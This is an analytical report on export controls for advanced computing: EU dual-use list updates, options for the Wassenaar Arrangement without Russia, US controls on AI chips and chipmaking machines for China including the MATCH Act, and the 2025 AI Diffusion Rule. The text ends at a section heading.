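The Commission used the method again on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that this second update combined decisions three of the regimes took in 2025 with additional commitments by member states. It added more advanced computing chips, machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time, and equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The German software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) also lists equipment for depositing thin layers of molybdenum and ruthenium. The update took effect on 20 November 2026.

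An exporter needs a licence to send any item listed in Annex I outside the EU, but the listing does not determine whether the national licensing office grants one. Two EU members applying the same list can therefore reach different decisions about the same Chinese or Indian buyer.

### Expulsion, a new regime or matching lists

American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, which could mean removing Russia from the regime or continuing the regime's work without Russia. CSIS considers three possibilities.

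Expelling Russia would leave the regime's lists, secretariat and other members in place. But Wassenaar has no procedure for removing a member, and creating or using one would need consensus, including Russia's. Russia is unlikely to leave voluntarily, because membership gives it international standing and a way to block proposals that could harm its interests. Trying to force it out might also drive away other members. The five that stayed out of the 2022 coalition have not agreed to treat Russia as an adversary in their own export policies, and would have reason to worry about the precedent.

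A new regime could choose its members and avoid the veto. It could also copy the Wassenaar lists on its first day without dissolving the old regime. In his *General Debate Statement* (2026), György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, called the lists "a public good" open to all countries, and non-members such as Israel, Singapore and Taiwan already use similar ones. CSIS considers a new regime impractical for most governments, partly because many have built their national laws around the Wassenaar lists, but copying the lists would weaken that objection.

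Agreeing on the group's purpose is harder. European governments fear that a club of American allies would openly target China and endanger their trade with it. Limiting membership to states willing to target China openly might leave out important suppliers, but admitting everyone with relevant technology could soon lead to the same disagreements as in Wassenaar. Some experts therefore favour several small groups, each including the main producers of a particular technology.

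Matching national lists requires the least agreement and is the only one of the three options that governments have used on a large scale. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that more and more states, and the EU, have responded to Russia's veto by controlling the disputed items themselves. Each government can act when it is ready, and Wassenaar can continue to handle the subjects on which Russia still agrees. This approach also gives up little protection against undercutting, because Wassenaar never required a member to consult before approving a sale that another had refused.

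Its weaknesses are uneven coverage and dependence on the United States. National lists can differ in wording and scope, so an exporter may need a licence in one country but not another. Countries without matching controls can still be sources or transit points. Japan's trade ministry has proposed working more closely with Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, which are outside Wassenaar. CSIS warned that the United States might go back to applying its own law abroad if its partners did not adopt equivalent controls.

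US policy can also diverge from that of its allies. SIPRI found that Western states coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because US policy had changed. Those embargoes are separate from the dual-use controls, but both depend on governments continuing to share the same aims. CoCom's members at least had a committee where they could debate an exception before a sale.

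## China: controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, or to sell machines that could make such chips there. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications. The United States acted alone, and Wassenaar was unlikely to adopt the controls because Russia could veto them. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips, so the United States could restrict their sale largely by itself. It needed its allies' help to restrict the machines, because only Dutch or Japanese firms make some of them.

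BIS justified the controls on military grounds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 chip rules, it said that China wanted advanced chips to develop AI models that would help it surpass American and allied forces, and that such models could improve weapons and surveillance systems. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes a wider aim from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and "No way are we going to let them catch up." The controls would fail by Raimondo's standard if China built a chatbot as good as an American one, though that would reveal little about China's weapons.

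Since 2003, civilian firms in China had been able to buy general-purpose American processors without a licence. The United States blocked sales of cutting-edge chips only to customers with open ties to the Chinese military, but shell companies bought the chips on the military's behalf. The 2022 controls therefore applied the same licence requirement to all buyers in China, civilian or military.

### How BIS measures a chip

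Under the 2022 rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence only if it could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market that did AI calculations just as fast but had slower links to other chips. BIS concluded that such chips still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and relied on computing power, as the National Law Review explains.

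BIS calls its measure total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-and-add operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula counts each one as two operations, and so do manufacturers' data sheets, which means that anyone can find a chip's TPP by multiplying its advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

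1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The H100 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length.

Buyers can evade a threshold for single chips in the same way as the computer limits of the 1990s. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS wanted to stop them from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia split the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold,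 but a density of still about 19. A chip also needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, so Nvidia would have to split the design into ten chips to avoid the licence requirement.

According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, a further band covers less powerful chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS said some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It created a licence exception for this band that required exporters to notify the agency before shipping to China. It also left some high-end gaming chips outside the strictest control.

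These tests are more careful than the old MTOPS limits, but they share the weakness of ignoring how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. TPP measures only how fast the chip can calculate.

### The headquarters test

A rule that applied only to China's territory would have let a Chinese company put the same chips in a data centre abroad, so in October 2023 BIS added a test based on ownership. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state, such as China.

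For example, an American cloud company could install H100s in a Frankfurt data centre without a licence, but a Chinese cloud company's German subsidiary would need one to buy the same chips for a site there, and BIS would presume denial. BIS said it was targeting Chinese firms that might set up cloud or data servers abroad to keep training AI models. The rule depends on who owns the buyer, so it does not by itself stop a Chinese firm from renting chips owned by someone else.

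The foreign direct product rule extends the test to chips made outside the United States, which matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and those of many other designers. Because a factory may not know the TPP of a customer's design, BIS told factories to look more closely at orders for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. If a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world places such an order, the factory should assume that it probably needs a licence unless it can establish otherwise.

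The 2023 rule also extended licensing to several dozen other countries from which chips might reach China, though BIS generally presumed approval for buyers there without a parent company in China or another D:5 country. The rule did not cover deemed exports, so an American chip firm could still show the controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff in California without needing a licence under these provisions.

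China is ineligible because it is under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules list nothing the Chinese government could do to regain access. A Chinese company cannot qualify by proving that its work is harmless, as a Soviet buyer sometimes could under CoCom, so its best hope is a change in American policy.

### The H20 and the H200

After October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370, and its density is about 2.9. A TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have made it subject to export controls.

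The H20 is better at running models than its TPP suggests. It has more memory than the H100, and the memory is faster. When a model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time reading from memory, so the H20 can rival the H100 at this work despite calculating at less than a sixth of the speed. It is much worse for training, which depends more on calculation.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips they sold in China.

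President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Both have a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20.

BIS put the decision into its rules in January 2026, moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The seller had to show that exports would not delay American orders and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. For each product, the computing power shipped to China could not exceed half of what the seller had supplied to American customers. The buyer had to have security procedures against misuse.

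| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023, then presumption of denial |
| H20 | 2,370 | No licence needed until April 2025; BIS granted licences from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

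In early December 2026 the United States still considered H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The payments are hard to reconcile with the reason BIS gave for the controls. The 25% that Nvidia pays to the US Treasury does not change how much an H200 would help China's armed forces, and if the chip would not help them, the government has no security reason to require a licence. Taking a share of the revenue also gives the government an interest in approving more sales. The arrangement is legally questionable too, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead, which applies when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

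Some arguments for the sales do not depend on the payments. Lutnick argued that selling China an older chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Sales would also take customers from Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative, and help fund Nvidia's research. In the 1990s, American computer firms had also argued that export sales helped fund their research.

The argument depends on whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Huawei could supply everything that Chinese firms wanted, each H200 sold in China would take a sale from Huawei and add little to the country's computing power. If Huawei cannot meet demand, Chinese firms will use both, so they would have more computing power now and Huawei would still sell all it could make. The evidence on Chinese output supports the second possibility, at least through 2025.

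### Why the machines needed allied consent

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them. The hardest step to copy is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can help make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes a layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon make other important equipment.

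The United States could stop its own toolmakers from selling to China, but Chinese factories would then turn to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Soon after the October 2022 rules, an American official acknowledged that the controls would lose effect over time unless other countries joined. Chinese officials warned those countries not to join, and China's ambassador to the Netherlands said his country "won't just swallow this".

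ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the negotiations mainly concerned DUV machines and other tools. The three governments reportedly reached an agreement early in 2023 but did not publish it. The agreement made the machine controls plurilateral, though each country adopted its own version.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, effective July 2023, under a foreign trade law from 1949. The Dutch regulation took effect that September and covered some of ASML's DUV machines. It relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licensing to two older DUV models. The United States had already restricted some sales of these models under its own rules, so the change returned decisions on those sales to the Dutch government.

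The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, months before they took effect, and Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. The Financial Times found that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS had said it brought in the American controls quickly because of the risk of stockpiling.

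### What allied law allows

The Dutch and Japanese governments could put a machine on a control list, but they lacked several other powers that the United States used. CSIS compared the main supplier countries' laws as of early 2025 and found that none outside the United States had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. None of these countries had controls on advanced chips that applied to China as a whole, except Taiwan in part.

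The EU and its members had no counterpart to the US Entity List and had to use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. Japan's list of restricted buyers covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The allies could control their citizens' services only when these contributed to weapons of mass destruction. The United States used the same legal ground to ban helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, arguing that such chips "could involve 'support'" for those weapons. Its allies did not accept this interpretation.

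Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that a Dutch or Japanese engineer could still help an advanced Chinese factory when an American could not. He said a Dutch or Japanese firm could also sell a Chinese toolmaker items that its American competitor had to withhold. Japan's licensing policy was also looser. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

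A simple control list can fail when firms move production abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where Japanese export licensing did not apply. In the same position, the United States could have used its foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with its technology.

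CSIS concludes that law explains only part of the gap. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their 2023 controls under powers they had long held, so they could have acted sooner. They may have lacked the political will, or the United States may have handled the diplomacy badly. The controls also put sales at risk, since China was one of the largest markets for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

The United States moved back towards acting alone in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign machines that contained even one American chip, and counted any chip made with American equipment as American. CSIS reads this definition as covering effectively every chip in the world. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls, but not South Korea, so the rule restricted South Korean sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to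 China.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, U.S. senators from both parties proposed the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which would press allies to adopt American policy by a deadline. Despite its title, it would be a unilateral law. Its sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that those countries cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

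The original bill sets out the following steps:

- Within 60 days of the law's enactment, the Commerce and State Departments would list the machines and Chinese factories to control, while American diplomats asked allied suppliers to adopt matching controls.
- Within 150 days, the departments would certify to Congress either that each supplier country had done so or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm US security.
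- If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's machines. It could do this directly or by restricting the parts inside them.
- The departments could postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, for a country that was taking verifiable steps to comply.

American jurisdiction would cover a Dutch machine with any American content, however little, or with any chip presumed to come from American technology. If the Netherlands later adopted matching controls, the Commerce Department could lift its own, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had weakened theirs.

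To satisfy the bill, an ally would need a policy of refusing, not just licensing, exports of the listed machines to all of China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. It would also have to refuse sales to particular Chinese companies, including Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. The restrictions would have to cover servicing, including remote troubleshooting and software updates. Cutting off servicing could hurt Chinese factories quickly, because they already have many of these complex machines, which need regular maintenance.

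The United States offered its partners a similar choice over Russia in 2022, but most of them wanted to restrict Russia anyway. The licence exception of September 2024 required less, because it let each country decide who received a controlled item. Under the MATCH Act, an ally would have to accept an American decision about China.

The bill also has a test for when a machine is worth controlling, a question that Goodman and colleagues raised about computers in 1995. It would cover a machine if no country of concern could make enough comparable machines to meet 75% of demand from those countries. However, the definition refers to production on the date of enactment. Read literally, it would keep a machine under control even if Chinese firms learned to make it two years later. DUV immersion machines, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, would be on the list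 regardless of this test.

### European objections and the December 2026 defence bill

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, and Jetten, the prime minister, promised to do everything in their power to have the proposal dropped. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. These statements concern who decides on the restrictions, and none of the officials denied that some machines are too sensitive to sell to China.

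The Dutch technology site IO+, in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were also at risk. Stanciuc reports that China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, while a later IO+ article puts the share at about one-fifth. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but India's home-built supercomputers give the argument some support. However, China was already spending heavily on domestic toolmakers before 2022, and a ban on servicing would hurt its factories long before those toolmakers could replace ASML.

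The H200 sales make the American request harder to defend, because Washington is asking Dutch and Japanese firms to give up revenue in China while taking a share of Nvidia's revenue there. Supporters of the bill can answer that machines should be controlled more strictly because a lithography machine can help produce chips for many years, while an H200 is a single chip that will soon be out of date. This makes strategic sense, but Dutch ministers still have to explain to voters why ASML should give up the sales.

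In the summer of 2026, Congress began moving three chip measures towards the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). They had gained momentum after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

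IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on the morning of 8 December, reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington to argue against the act. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act.

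The released version is weaker than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that suppliers can currently sell to China, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). McGuire said the bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Other provisions would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make companies track their chips. The House had yet to vote on the bill when the text came out.

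### Chip output and computing shortages in China

The controls have probably had their clearest effect on the number of advanced chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimated that Nvidia delivered about a million H20s to China in 2024. Some outside estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher than Kessler's, and he had a reason to give a low figure because it suggested that his agency's controls were working.

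Output was growing, however. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Some of Huawei's earlier production relied on foreign parts. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million chip components that ended up with Huawei despite the controls. China's own factories have to make such components on DUV machines and lack high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024.

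China is trying to build the EUV machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate the necessary light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for producing them was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The prototype supports ASML's warning that controls encourage Chinese competitors. It also suggests that the refusal of EUV machines, which began before 2022, will have held China back for most of a decade.

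Chinese AI companies have said they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model lagged behind the leading closed models in world knowledge because it was trained with less computation. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the following month that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research, while American laboratories could devote far more to experiments.

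These statements are good evidence of a shortage, since companies seldom advertise their weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the controls caused it. American laboratories also complain that they have too few chips, even though they have more money to spend. Chinese companies would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips without the controls, but nobody knows how many.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

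The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on 3 December 2026. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it consists of. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

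A gap of three months is a poor result by the standard of Raimondo, who spoke in 2023 of a lead of a couple of years. But her figure was a loose political claim and Raschka's comes from general benchmark scores, so comparing them does not show how quickly the gap has closed. Raschka also compared only models that the public can use. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer. Epoch AI's result for cybersecurity suggests that the lead may also be longer in some of the fields that matter most to the military.

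DeepSeek's success is the best-known argument against the controls. Its R1 model surprised investors so much in January 2025 that the Nasdaq, an American stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.1% in a day. However, DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023, and an earlier model on A100 chips stockpiled before October 2022. Its success shows that the first version of the controls had a serious gap and that a skilled team could do a lot with limited hardware, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when the gap is closed.

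Chinese developers can also learn from American models without buying more chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of using fake accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models for training. If such copying explains part of why the gap between American and Chinese models is small, chip controls could be working as intended and still fail to preserve the American lead. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict controls, and its accusation does not establish how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

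The case that the controls have worked is therefore stronger for computing power than for model quality. A company with too few chips can still train one excellent model, especially if it learns from others. It will have more trouble running that model for hundreds of millions of users or testing many new ideas at once, and benchmark scores for a single model do not measure those difficulties. A military with too few chips would have similar trouble running large numbers of AI agents.

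Sceptics can reply that the United States also has more capital and had a head start in AI, so China might have had less computing power even with free trade, and that the controls gave Huawei a protected home market from which it may eventually become a competitor abroad. Supporters need to show that the delay outweighs this disadvantage, a difficulty CoCom's defenders also faced. The H200 licences have made this even harder to show, because any Chinese progress after January 2026 may be partly due to chips that the United States chose to sell.

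## The AI Diffusion Rule: limits on chips for most of the world

At the end of 2024, applications for US licences to export advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial, but Polish or Brazilian companies could import any number of these chips without a US licence. The Biden administration worried that chips could leak to China through such countries, and that companies might begin training the most powerful AI models in places where the United States had little influence.

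On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration announced a rule to deal with both. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. The terms depended mainly on the buyer's country and its relations with the United States. The United States adopted the rule unilaterally and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so the limits never applied in practice.

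### Three groups of countries

The rule covered the chips already under the strictest controls on China, such as the H100. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to these chips, whatever their destination. The Diffusion Rule limited the total computing power a country could import, whereas the tiers of the 1990s had limited the power of each computer, which buyers could get round by linking many small ones.

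The top group was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were European: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company in one of these places could generally buy chips without a licence or a cap if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in the group, so an Indian company's subsidiary in Paris did not qualify. Buyers had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group, and not to rent them to outside companies for training the most advanced models.

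The bottom group was Country Group D:5 and Macau, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 countries in D:5 at the time, including China, Russia and Iran.

Every other country was in the middle group and had a cap. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries. That seems too low, since subtracting the other two groups from the 193 UN members leaves about 150.

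### What 790 million TPP would buy

For a middle-group country, BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached a combined TPP of 790 million. After that, it would refuse every application. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027. It did not count chips that a country had imported before 2025, or chips that later broke, left the country or got lost.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap in H100s was:

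790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same number. The cap limited total computing power, so a country that bought Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would have reached it at about 22,000 chips. The rule did not cover the weaker H20, so purchases of it did not count toward the cap.

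India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Luxembourg. Giving both countries the same cap makes sense as a way to limit where companies can train very large models, because the computing power a model needs does not depend on the host country's population, but it would be an odd way to share out a useful technology.

A government could double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House said these agreements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with American ones. BIS would then add the country to a published list, which was empty when the rule came out. An exporter that wanted to sell beyond the cap could start the process by giving BIS the names of foreign officials to contact.

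Several kinds of sale did not count toward the cap. The table shows the main limits that applied outside the top group, converted at 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Route | Limit | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after an agreement with the United States | 1.58 billion TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
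| Trusted operator, national authorisation | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Trusted operator, universal authorisation | 25% of the company's computing power across the middle group, and 7% in any one country | Depends on the company |

The small-order exception let a university or a hospital buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It had to buy them directly, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within its limit. The limit applied to the parent company, so a firm could not buy more by ordering through subsidiaries. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, notes that these orders did not count towards the national cap. Thirty separate buyers could therefore have imported more in one year than the cap allowed in three. BIS could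 accept this because 1,700 chips in each of thirty places are much less useful for training a frontier model than 50,000 in one.

BIS also exempted chips that private companies needed to develop, make or store other chips and computers, so that the caps would not disrupt supply chains in countries that assemble servers.

### Trusted data-centre operators

Companies that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries could apply to become "validated end users", meaning operators that BIS had checked in advance. BIS offered two kinds of authorisation.

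Universal verified end user status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and let them build data centers in any country outside the bottom group. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one. It also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, a requirement that French and Japanese companies did not face. The American company could still have installed more chips in India than the cap allowed all ordinary buyers there combined.

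The national authorisation was also open to companies from the middle group, but a company needed a separate one for each country in which it wanted to build. The limits in the table applied to each company separately, so several companies could each have reached them in the same country. BIS set the limits so that a middle-group company could keep growing but would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that BIS expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

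A national operator's status also depended on its government. One part of the rule required an agreement between that government and the United States for approval, while another said only that BIS might seek assurances first. If either government withdrew from an agreement, the operator could lose its status.

Both kinds of operator had to meet security conditions. Their data centres needed an annual outside audit against US government standards, a windowless server area, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and let its officials inspect their records. An applicant for the national authorisation also had to explain how it could prove its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested timing how long a signal took to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby, since a long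 delay could mean the chips had moved.

Other conditions concerned China. An operator had to have no ties to Chinese military or intelligence organisations and had to report its joint ventures with Chinese companies. However good its physical security, it had to stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment made by companies from the bottom group, such as Huawei. Operators, including non-American ones, also had to follow American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology.

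Operators needed further permission to train models above a set size in the middle group of countries, but not to run them there for customers. The rule's separate export control on model weights used the same size threshold.

### Who belonged in the top group

BIS gave two criteria for the list of 18. A country needed government measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. The first concerns capacity, while the second is close to a test of alliance. BIS published no assessment of individual countries with the rule and set out no procedure for joining the list.

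Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Türkiye and the three Baltic states. So were Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and India, although India had by then joined three of the four export control regimes with American support. Taiwan was in the top group despite belonging to none of the regimes.

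The list seems less arbitrary when the allies are grouped by what they offer the United States. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are its closest intelligence partners. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make chips, memory or chipmaking equipment, and American controls on China depend on their cooperation. The other ten are all in western or northern Europe. The list included no part of the old communist bloc except the former East Germany, although the United States had put Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in its top tier for computer exports in 1999. It also left out Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Türkiye, which had been members of CoCom.

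Differences in enforcement might explain some of these omissions. EU members share a dual-use list, but some are probably better than others at catching diverted shipments. But without published assessments, Portugal could not know what it lacked that Ireland had, or what it would have to change. By contrast, India could point to a list of seven steps when it sought its nuclear exemption in 2008.

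The division also separated members of the EU's single market. A German company can normally move equipment to its own data centre in Warsaw without an export licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have needed American permission to move H100s it had bought under the exception for allies. Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioners for trade and technology, objected on the day of the announcement. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

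### The case for the rule

BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, so a government that controls where the clusters go can influence where companies train such models. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips did not require a licence. A worldwide licence requirement would also let the US government see where the chips were and who was using them.

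BIS designed the limits to delay the spread of the largest clusters around the world, rather than stop it, so that it would have time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. It accepted that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need data centres abroad. The rule therefore put no new limits on using American models over the internet.

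The White House also had a commercial aim. It said it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, published by the research organisation RAND the day after the announcement, Heim (2025) asks whether export controls can create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. That goal is much more ambitious than stopping smugglers, because it requires other countries to want American chips enough to accept the conditions attached to them.

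The two security aims support different parts of the rule. The risk of diversion is a good reason for audits, inspections and customer checks. It is a weaker reason for a fixed national cap, since a well-guarded data centre in Lisbon is no more likely to be a source of smuggled chips if Portugal already has another. The cap makes more sense as a way to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and a few allied countries. Many middle-group governments had more reason to resent that aim, because they could reduce the risk of diversion by improving their customs services but could do little to join the allies Washington favoured most.

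Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identifies a technical weakness in export controls of this kind, which assume that developers make models more capable mainly by training them with ever more computing power. By early 2025, developers were also getting better results by letting models reason for longer before answering. If progress came increasingly from such methods, keeping the largest training clusters in trusted countries would give less control over who had advanced AI. A cap on chips would still have some effect, because longer reasoning also takes computing power, but it would then restrict everyday use of AI as well as the training of frontier models.

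### Objections from industry and the fear of losing buyers to China

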